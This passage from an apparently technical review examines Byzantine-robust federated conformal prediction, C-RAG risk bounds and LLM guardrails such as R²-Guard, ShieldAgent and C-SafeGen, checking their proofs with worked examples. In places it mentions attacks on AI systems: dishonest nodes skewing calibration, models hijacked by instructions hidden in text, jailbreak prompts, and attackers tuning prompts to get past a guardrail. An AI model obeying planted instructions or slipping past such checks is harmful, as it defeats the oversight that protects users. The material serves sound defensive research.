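H·z/(2√n) × (1 + (N_m/n) × 2/(1 − τ)).

Here n is the number of calibration cases at the smallest honest client, N_m is the total number at the clients reporting false scores, τ is K_m/K_b, and z is Φ⁻¹(1 − β/(2HK_b)). The first factor, abbreviated r, bounds how far any honest client's histogram can differ by chance from the true distribution, summed over all H bins.

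The second factor comes from bounding how far an undetected liar's histogram can be from an honest one. If a liar passes the filter, the server must have removed an honest client with a maliciousness score at least as high. Honest histograms are within 2r of each other, so that client's score is at most 2r, and so is the liar's. Since enough of the liar's neighbours are honest, its histogram must be within 2r(K_b − 1)/(K_b − K_m) of one of theirs, so an undetected liar can shift the average only slightly.

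The result is much weaker than the argument. With ten clients of equal size, two of which report false scores, ten bins and 95 percent confidence, z is 3.42. If each client has 10,000 cases, r is 0.171. Multiplying r by the second factor, 1 + 2 × 2/0.75 = 6.33, gives a penalty of 108 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With a million cases per client, the penalty is still 11 points.

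Much of this comes from one loose step in the proof. The influence of clients that report false scores depends on their share of the retained data, which here is at most two clients out of eight. The proof instead divides the size of their data by that of the smallest honest client's, as if their share were 2/1. Dividing by the total retained data reduces the second factor from 6.3 to 1.7.

The factor H is avoidable too. Coverage depends only on the share of scores at or below the threshold, so the server could compare clients by the largest gap between their cumulative shares. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error of a cumulative share at all points at once, with no factor for the number of bins. An appendix to the paper uses this inequality but still multiplies by H, which lowers r only from 0.171 to 0.170. The last column below applies the same filtering argument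 to cumulative gaps. This version of Rob-FCP would need its own tests.

| Cases per client | Main penalty as published | With the retained total | With cumulative gaps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 108 points | 29 points | 2.8 points |
| 100,000 | 34 points | 9 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 11 points | 2.9 points | 0.3 points |

Kang and colleagues plot their bounds against measured coverage on Tiny-ImageNet and call them tight, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Tiny-ImageNet has 20,000 images outside its training set. Even if all of them were used for calibration, ten clients would have 2,000 each, and the main penalty in the example would be 242 points. With no clients reporting false scores, it would still be about 39. The paper doesn't state how many clients, bins or cases were used for the plot, so anyone who wants to cite it should take the settings from the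 released code and recompute the bounds.

The penalty for differences between honest clients is N_m·σ/(n(1 − τ)), where σ is the largest ℓ1 distance (sum of absolute differences) between two honest clients' true histograms. If 5 percent of scores fall in different bins, σ is 0.1, which adds a penalty of another 27 points in the example. More data doesn't reduce this penalty if every client's data grows by the same factor. The derivation omits a σ for the honest clients that the filter wrongly removes, but the loose division more than makes up for this when clients are of equal size. Correcting both would make the penalty in the example 13 points. The derivation also treats a bound on ℓ2 distance as a bound on ℓ1 distance, which can be √H times larger. Running the filter on ℓ1 distance fixes this, and it worked about as well in the paper's comparison.

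### What the server has to know or assume

Clients that report false scores must be a minority. If they were the majority and agreed with each other, the filter would remove the honest clients. The server must also know each client's true number of cases, since a client that could inflate its number would get more weight. Kang and colleagues argue that the server has these numbers from the training phase.

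The assumption that honest clients are alike is the hardest to meet. A children's hospital may have unusual scores for good reasons, but Rob-FCP would treat them as false and compute the threshold for its patients without their data. The theorem also assumes independent cases within each client, but the SHHS calibration and test data contain about 2.5 million half-minute recordings from only 2,514 patients, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of recordings.

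Two later methods deal with honest differences between clients. *Personalized Federated Conformal Prediction with Localization* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds prediction sets for one client while using information from the others. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) calibrates for groups chosen in advance, such as demographic groups, which may overlap and span clients. Both suggest how a defence might avoid penalising a hospital for having unusual patients, though neither filters out false reports.

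### Attacks outside calibration

Rob-FCP takes the trained model as given. If lying clients also corrupt the training, honest calibration still gives the right coverage, but the prediction sets grow because the model is worse. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction*, tested this on a regression task with interval outputs, using 100 simulated clients, 20 of them lying. Rob-FCP kept coverage near 90 percent, but its intervals were 1.8 times as wide as those from their method. Their method combines Rob-FCP's filter with training rounds in which each client exchanges only a random 15 of the model's 50 parameters, which lets less of the lying clients' noise through. The theory in their longer paper assumes that lying clients add random noise without regard to which parameters they are sharing, so it doesn't cover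 attackers who adapt to what is shared.

A client might also compute its scores honestly from corrupted records, a case Kang and colleagues left to future work. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski prove guarantees for calibration data with altered inputs or labels by bounding how much the scores could change. Their bound requires a limit on the alterations, whereas Rob-FCP limits how many clients report false scores but not what those clients report.

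Institutions can also report false scores after calibration if they help answer each new case. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) considers language models that consult documents held by separate owners. Each owner, or node, scores every candidate answer, and a hub averages the scores. A dishonest node can report low scores during calibration, which lowers the threshold, and high scores later, which pushes the correct answer out of the prediction set.

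Dubey and colleagues guarantee coverage without trying to identify the dishonest nodes. The hub sets a maximum number A of dishonest nodes among the K nodes and has every node score the same calibration questions. It keeps an answer if at least one group of K − A or more nodes would keep it, using that group's scores for both the threshold and the new question. The honest nodes always form one of these groups, so coverage is at least 1 − α whatever the dishonest nodes report, with none of Rob-FCP's penalties for sample size.

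Using the same group for the threshold and the new score keeps the sets small. In one of their examples, 2 suspect nodes out of 16 report 0.8 throughout calibration, while the other 14 report 0. A group of 14 that includes both suspects has a threshold of 1.6/14, or about 0.114. On a new question, the 14 nodes that reported 0 give a wrong answer a score of 0.1, so a hub that took the threshold from one group and the new score from another would keep that answer. But every node, including the two suspects, scores the answer 0.1 higher than it scored the calibration questions. The answer's score therefore exceeds the threshold in every group, and the hub drops it.

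In tests with 16 copies of a small language model, some hijacked by instructions hidden in text, the method reached its 90 percent target. In simulations, raising the declared maximum number of nodes reporting false scores from two to six added only about 0.2 answers per question on average. The number of groups grows quickly, from 137 for 16 nodes with a maximum of two false reporters to 43,745 for 64 nodes with a maximum of three. Hospitals using the method would also need a set of calibration cases that all of them are allowed to see. Rob-FCP does not require such a set.

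## From prediction sets to guarantees for language models

COLEP and Rob-FCP both return sets of labels, which requires scoring every possible label. A language model has far too many possible answers for that. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-word strings. There is also rarely a single true answer, since people can word the same information in many ways. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the set with a conformal risk bound, a certified upper limit on the system's average error.

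### Bounding an average

Suppose a user runs a model on 1,000 calibration prompts, gives each answer an error between 0 and 1, and finds an average of 0.20. The average over all similar prompts may be higher, because the sample may happen to contain easier prompts. Hoeffding's inequality, which RSCP+ applies to noisy copies, can also bound this difference. With n = 1,000 prompts and a failure probability of δ = 0.1, the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is 0.034, so the user can say with 90 percent confidence that the true average is at most 0.234.

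C-RAG computes two sharper bounds and takes the lower one. One is the value b above 0.20 that solves h(0.20, b) = ln(1/δ)/n, where

h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This gives 0.228. The other, Bentkus's inequality, compares the errors with a binomial distribution and gives 0.224. All these bounds require prompts that are independent, not just exchangeable, and come from the population the model will later serve, but they assume nothing about the model itself.

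The paper's inequalities limit only the average error, although its wording suggests that the error of a new answer stays below the bound with 90 percent probability. If a fifth of the answers are completely wrong and the rest are perfect, the average error is 0.20 and the bound is 0.224, but each new answer has a 20 percent chance of exceeding the bound. The 90 percent refers to the calibration data, so up to one calibration in ten may give a bound below the true average. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that very bad answers can still occur and suggest more calibration examples as a remedy, but more examples would only help estimate the average more precisely, without making bad answers rarer.

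### What counts as an error

C-RAG applies the bound to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, a retriever searches a collection of texts for examples similar to the prompt and adds them to the start of the prompt. The user chooses how many examples to retrieve, how many answers to generate, and how similar those answers may be to each other.

In the experiments, the error is 1 minus ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference text share in the same order. Because ROUGE-L compares only wording, a wrong answer can have a lower error than a correct one. If the reference is "Meeting moved to Tuesday", the wrong answer "Meeting moved to Thursday" shares three of four words and has an error of 0.25, while the correct answer "New meeting day: Tuesday" shares only two and has an error of 0.5. The same formula works with any other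 error measure between 0 and 1.

When the model generates several answers, only the best one counts. In an example from the appendix, the prompt asks who won the 2020 World Cup, and the model generates three answers with a limit on how similar they can be. One correctly says that 2020 was not a World Cup year, while another wrongly blames the pandemic for the lack of a tournament. Because only the correct answer counts, a user who can't tell which one is correct gains much less than the bound suggests.

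### Choosing among settings

A user who computes the bound for 20 settings and picks the lowest can't claim 90 percent confidence in it, because that setting may have come out lowest by luck. C-RAG's second guarantee corrects for this by having the user fix a target for the average error and test each setting at a stricter level, δ/20 = 0.005 instead of 0.1. For a target of 0.25 and 1,000 examples, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality would accept a setting with a measured error of up to 0.199, compared with 0.216 for a single setting chosen in advance.

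With 90 percent confidence, all the accepted settings meet the target at once, so the user can choose any of them. The paper's proof assumes the 20 tests are independent. They aren't, because they use the same prompts, but the result still holds because adding up the 20 error probabilities doesn't require independence. C-RAG can also use a search that transfers each accepted setting's share of δ to the remaining settings, so that more of them pass.

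### When the prompts change

Users' prompts may come to differ from the calibration data. Theorem 2 in the paper allows for this if the Hellinger distance ρ between the old and new distributions has a known upper bound. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, and its square is 1 minus the sum of √(pq) over all cases, where p and q are a case's old and new probabilities. If one kind of prompt grows from 10 to 20 percent of the total and nothing else changes, ρ is about 0.1.

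Let R be the measured average error and s the standard deviation of the errors. The theorem first raises R to

R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × s,

then adds allowances for sampling error. The table applies it to 1,000 examples with R = 0.20, every answer either right or wrong, and 90 percent confidence.

| Shift ρ | Raised error, before sampling allowances | Final bound |
|---|---|---|
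| 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Even without shift, the bound is well above the earlier 0.224 because the theorem allows for sampling error several times. Kang and colleagues report that their bounds remain informative up to a ρ of about 0.2.

Their test of this theorem was mild because they gave the test examples random weights, without regard to which answers were bad, so the average error should have changed little. Putting the most weight on the worst answers would have been a harder test. In practice, the main difficulty is that the user has to assume a value for ρ, since calibration data contain no information about future prompts. An attacker can push ρ close to 1, where the theorem no longer applies, by sending only prompts of a kind that was rare in the calibration data.

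### Does retrieval provably help?

Kang and colleagues also set out to prove that retrieval lowers the bound. Their Theorem 1 concerns a simplified language model with one attention layer, in which each retrieved example is a single token. It calls an example positive if it has the same correct answer as the prompt. The conditions are that

- the retriever tells positive examples from negative ones better than chance, and does so consistently;
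- the model predicts better than chance without retrieval;
- the collection of texts is large;
- every positive example gets at least a share d of the model's attention;
- the number N of retrieved examples is greater than 2/d.

Retrieval then lowers the bound with probability at least 1 − p_t − p_r. The term p_t shrinks as the calibration set grows. For a very large collection, p_r is 25/(16N), where N is the number of retrieved examples. This is 0.10 for 15 examples and 0.31 for five.

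These conditions contradict each other. With 20 retrieved examples, d must be greater than 0.1, and the proof relies on at least ten of the 20 being positive. Those ten and the prompt itself, which also counts as a match, would need more than 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 of the attention, but attention shares add up to 1. The same contradiction arises for any N, so the theorem applies to no actual model, and the version for shifted data has the same flaw. The proof also moves from a better average margin between right and wrong answers to more right answers, which doesn't follow, because the average can rise when the model grows more confident where it was already right.

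The certificate doesn't need this theorem. A user can calibrate with and without retrieval and compare the two bounds, as Kang and colleagues did on four tasks: writing email subject lines (AESLC), making a sentence from given concepts (CommonGen), and turning structured data into text (DART, and E2E for restaurants). The retrieval collection combined 30 public datasets with more than 6 million documents. Of the four retrievers, BM25 matches words, while BAAI/bge, OpenAI's ada-002 and Biencoder-SFT compare numerical representations of meaning.

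All four retrievers lowered the bound. Biencoder-SFT, which its developers had trained on data from the same tasks, generally did best, though ada-002 beat it on CommonGen. The bounds exceeded the average errors on random test sets, in some cases by only about 0.001. The table gives the bounds for email subject lines with ada-002, at 90 percent confidence.

| Model | No retrieval | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
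|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.897 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.889 | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.772 |

A single example slightly raised the bound for Llama-2-7b, and Mistral's bound barely improved after the third. The bounds are high throughout, partly because a good subject line can be worded in many ways. A bound of 0.772 guarantees an average ROUGE-L of only 0.228.

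### What became of COLEP's rules

Unlike C-RAG, Kang's work on guardrails uses rules as COLEP does. Guardrails are models that check prompts and answers for unsafe content. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) starts with separate probabilities that a text is unsafe and that it belongs to categories such as self-harm. It combines these probabilities using weighted rules, as COLEP does, with either a Markov logic network or a faster probabilistic circuit.

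R²-Guard's main rules, unlike those quoted from COLEP's experiments, have the class of interest as their conclusion, as in "self-harm implies unsafe", so they can raise its probability. If the models assign probabilities of 0.48 to "unsafe" and 0.9 to "self-harm", a rule of weight 1.5 raises "unsafe" to 0.75. Other rules connect categories, such as "intent to self-harm implies self-harm". An operator can add a new category by editing the rules, without retraining the whole guardrail.

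Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with eight other guardrails on six benchmarks. They report that it beat LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, by 30.2 percent on the ToxicChat benchmark and by 59.5 percent against attacks designed to bypass safety measures. Rule weights learned from simulated scores worked about as well as those learned from labelled data. Kang and Li present the robustness as an experimental result and list no certificate among their contributions.

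*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies the rules to agents, AI systems that take actions such as buying a product or deleting data. GPT-4o extracts rules from laws and company policies and rewrites them in formal logic. ShieldAgent groups the rules into one probabilistic circuit per type of action. Before the agent acts, ShieldAgent determines which conditions hold, partly by running code, and compares the circuit's probabilities with and without the action. It allows the action if the difference is at least a chosen threshold ε.

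This condition guarantees only that the circuit's estimate passes the threshold, although Chen and colleagues write that it guarantees safety. Passing the threshold helps only if GPT-4o extracted the right rules and ShieldAgent judged the conditions correctly, and they derive no bound on how often the decision is wrong. In their tests, ShieldAgent beat the best earlier guardrail by 11.3 percent on their own benchmark and by 7.4 percent on average on three others. It found 90.1 percent of the violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of safe behaviour.

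### A guardrail with a certificate

Another guardrail paper, *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), uses C-RAG's bound but measures error as 1 minus the probability that a guardrail model gives to "safe". As the language model writes, the guardrail checks each completed claim. If a claim looks unsafe, the system goes back to the end of the previous claim and tries again.

On two benchmarks of harmful requests, this method had the lowest measured risk and the lowest bound of the six methods compared. Part of that advantage arises because the same guardrail steers the writing and scores the result. The bound also leaves out harm that the guardrail misses. For example, if 10 percent of answers are harmful and the guardrail misses half of them, the measured risk is 0.05, and with 1,000 examples Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.084. This bound is valid for the harm the guardrail detects,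 but it is below the true rate of 0.10.

The requests contained attack text optimised against the underlying language model. An attacker who also studied the guardrail would produce different prompts, which the bound doesn't cover.

C-SafeGen also includes a theorem that going back and retrying gives the same distribution of answers as discarding every unsafe answer and starting again, but this is false in general. Suppose the model opens with A or B equally often, both openings are safe, and the continuation is safe 10 percent of the time after A and 90 percent of the time after B. Starting again would leave A in 10 percent of the final answers, while retrying only the continuation would leave it in 50 percent. The risk bound is unaffected, because it comes from measuring the finished system.

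### The dispute over certificates

Kang's personal web page lists "certifiable safety guarantees" for language models and agents among the aims of the research. C-RAG, a joint paper, calls certified control of errors particularly important before deployment in safety-critical settings. In C-SafeGen, Kang and colleagues argue that safety training, guardrails and safer ways of generating text lack provable bounds and are therefore unsuitable for applications that demand strict assurance. They also link guarantees to regulatory compliance.

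Such bounds are useful in practice because they work for closed models, take little more work than an ordinary evaluation, and add a confidence level to a figure that developers often publish without one. There is little reason not to compute a bound for a stable task with a trustworthy error measure, such as sorting routine requests.

*CGRiC* (2026) criticises existing certificates for treating an answer as a whole, when a single false claim can spoil an otherwise accurate response. If each of ten claims has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error may be as high as 20 percent. The paper proposes bounds for individual claims and combines them according to how the claims depend on each other.

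*From Refusal to Recovery*, whose authors include Changliu Liu, Jaime Fernández Fisac and Andrea Bajcsy, argues that guardrail classifiers built on labelled examples are brittle in new hazardous situations, and that refusing to act is not always safe. The objection also applies to any certificate that uses a guardrail to measure safety, though the paper is not aimed at certificates. Kang and colleagues concede that their certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier, which may be incomplete or biased, and that new queries or attacks after deployment may compromise safety. They call for certificates that adapt during use.

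A guarantee against an attacker needs a different kind of proof. In *Certifiably Robust RAG Against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang et al. (2024) have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, then combine the answers securely. For certain queries, they can prove that the result stays accurate even if an attacker who knows the defence inserts a few malicious passages. Unlike C-RAG's guarantee, which covers only an average, this one holds for individual queries, but only against this form of attack.

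Rare, severe harms are the hardest to guard against with a bound on average risk. If 1,000 calibration answers contain no errors, C-RAG's formula still gives an upper bound of 0.0023 on the error rate at 90 percent confidence. For a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, that bound allows up to 230,000 harmful answers daily. Certifying a rate below one in a million would take about 2.3 million independent test answers without a failure.
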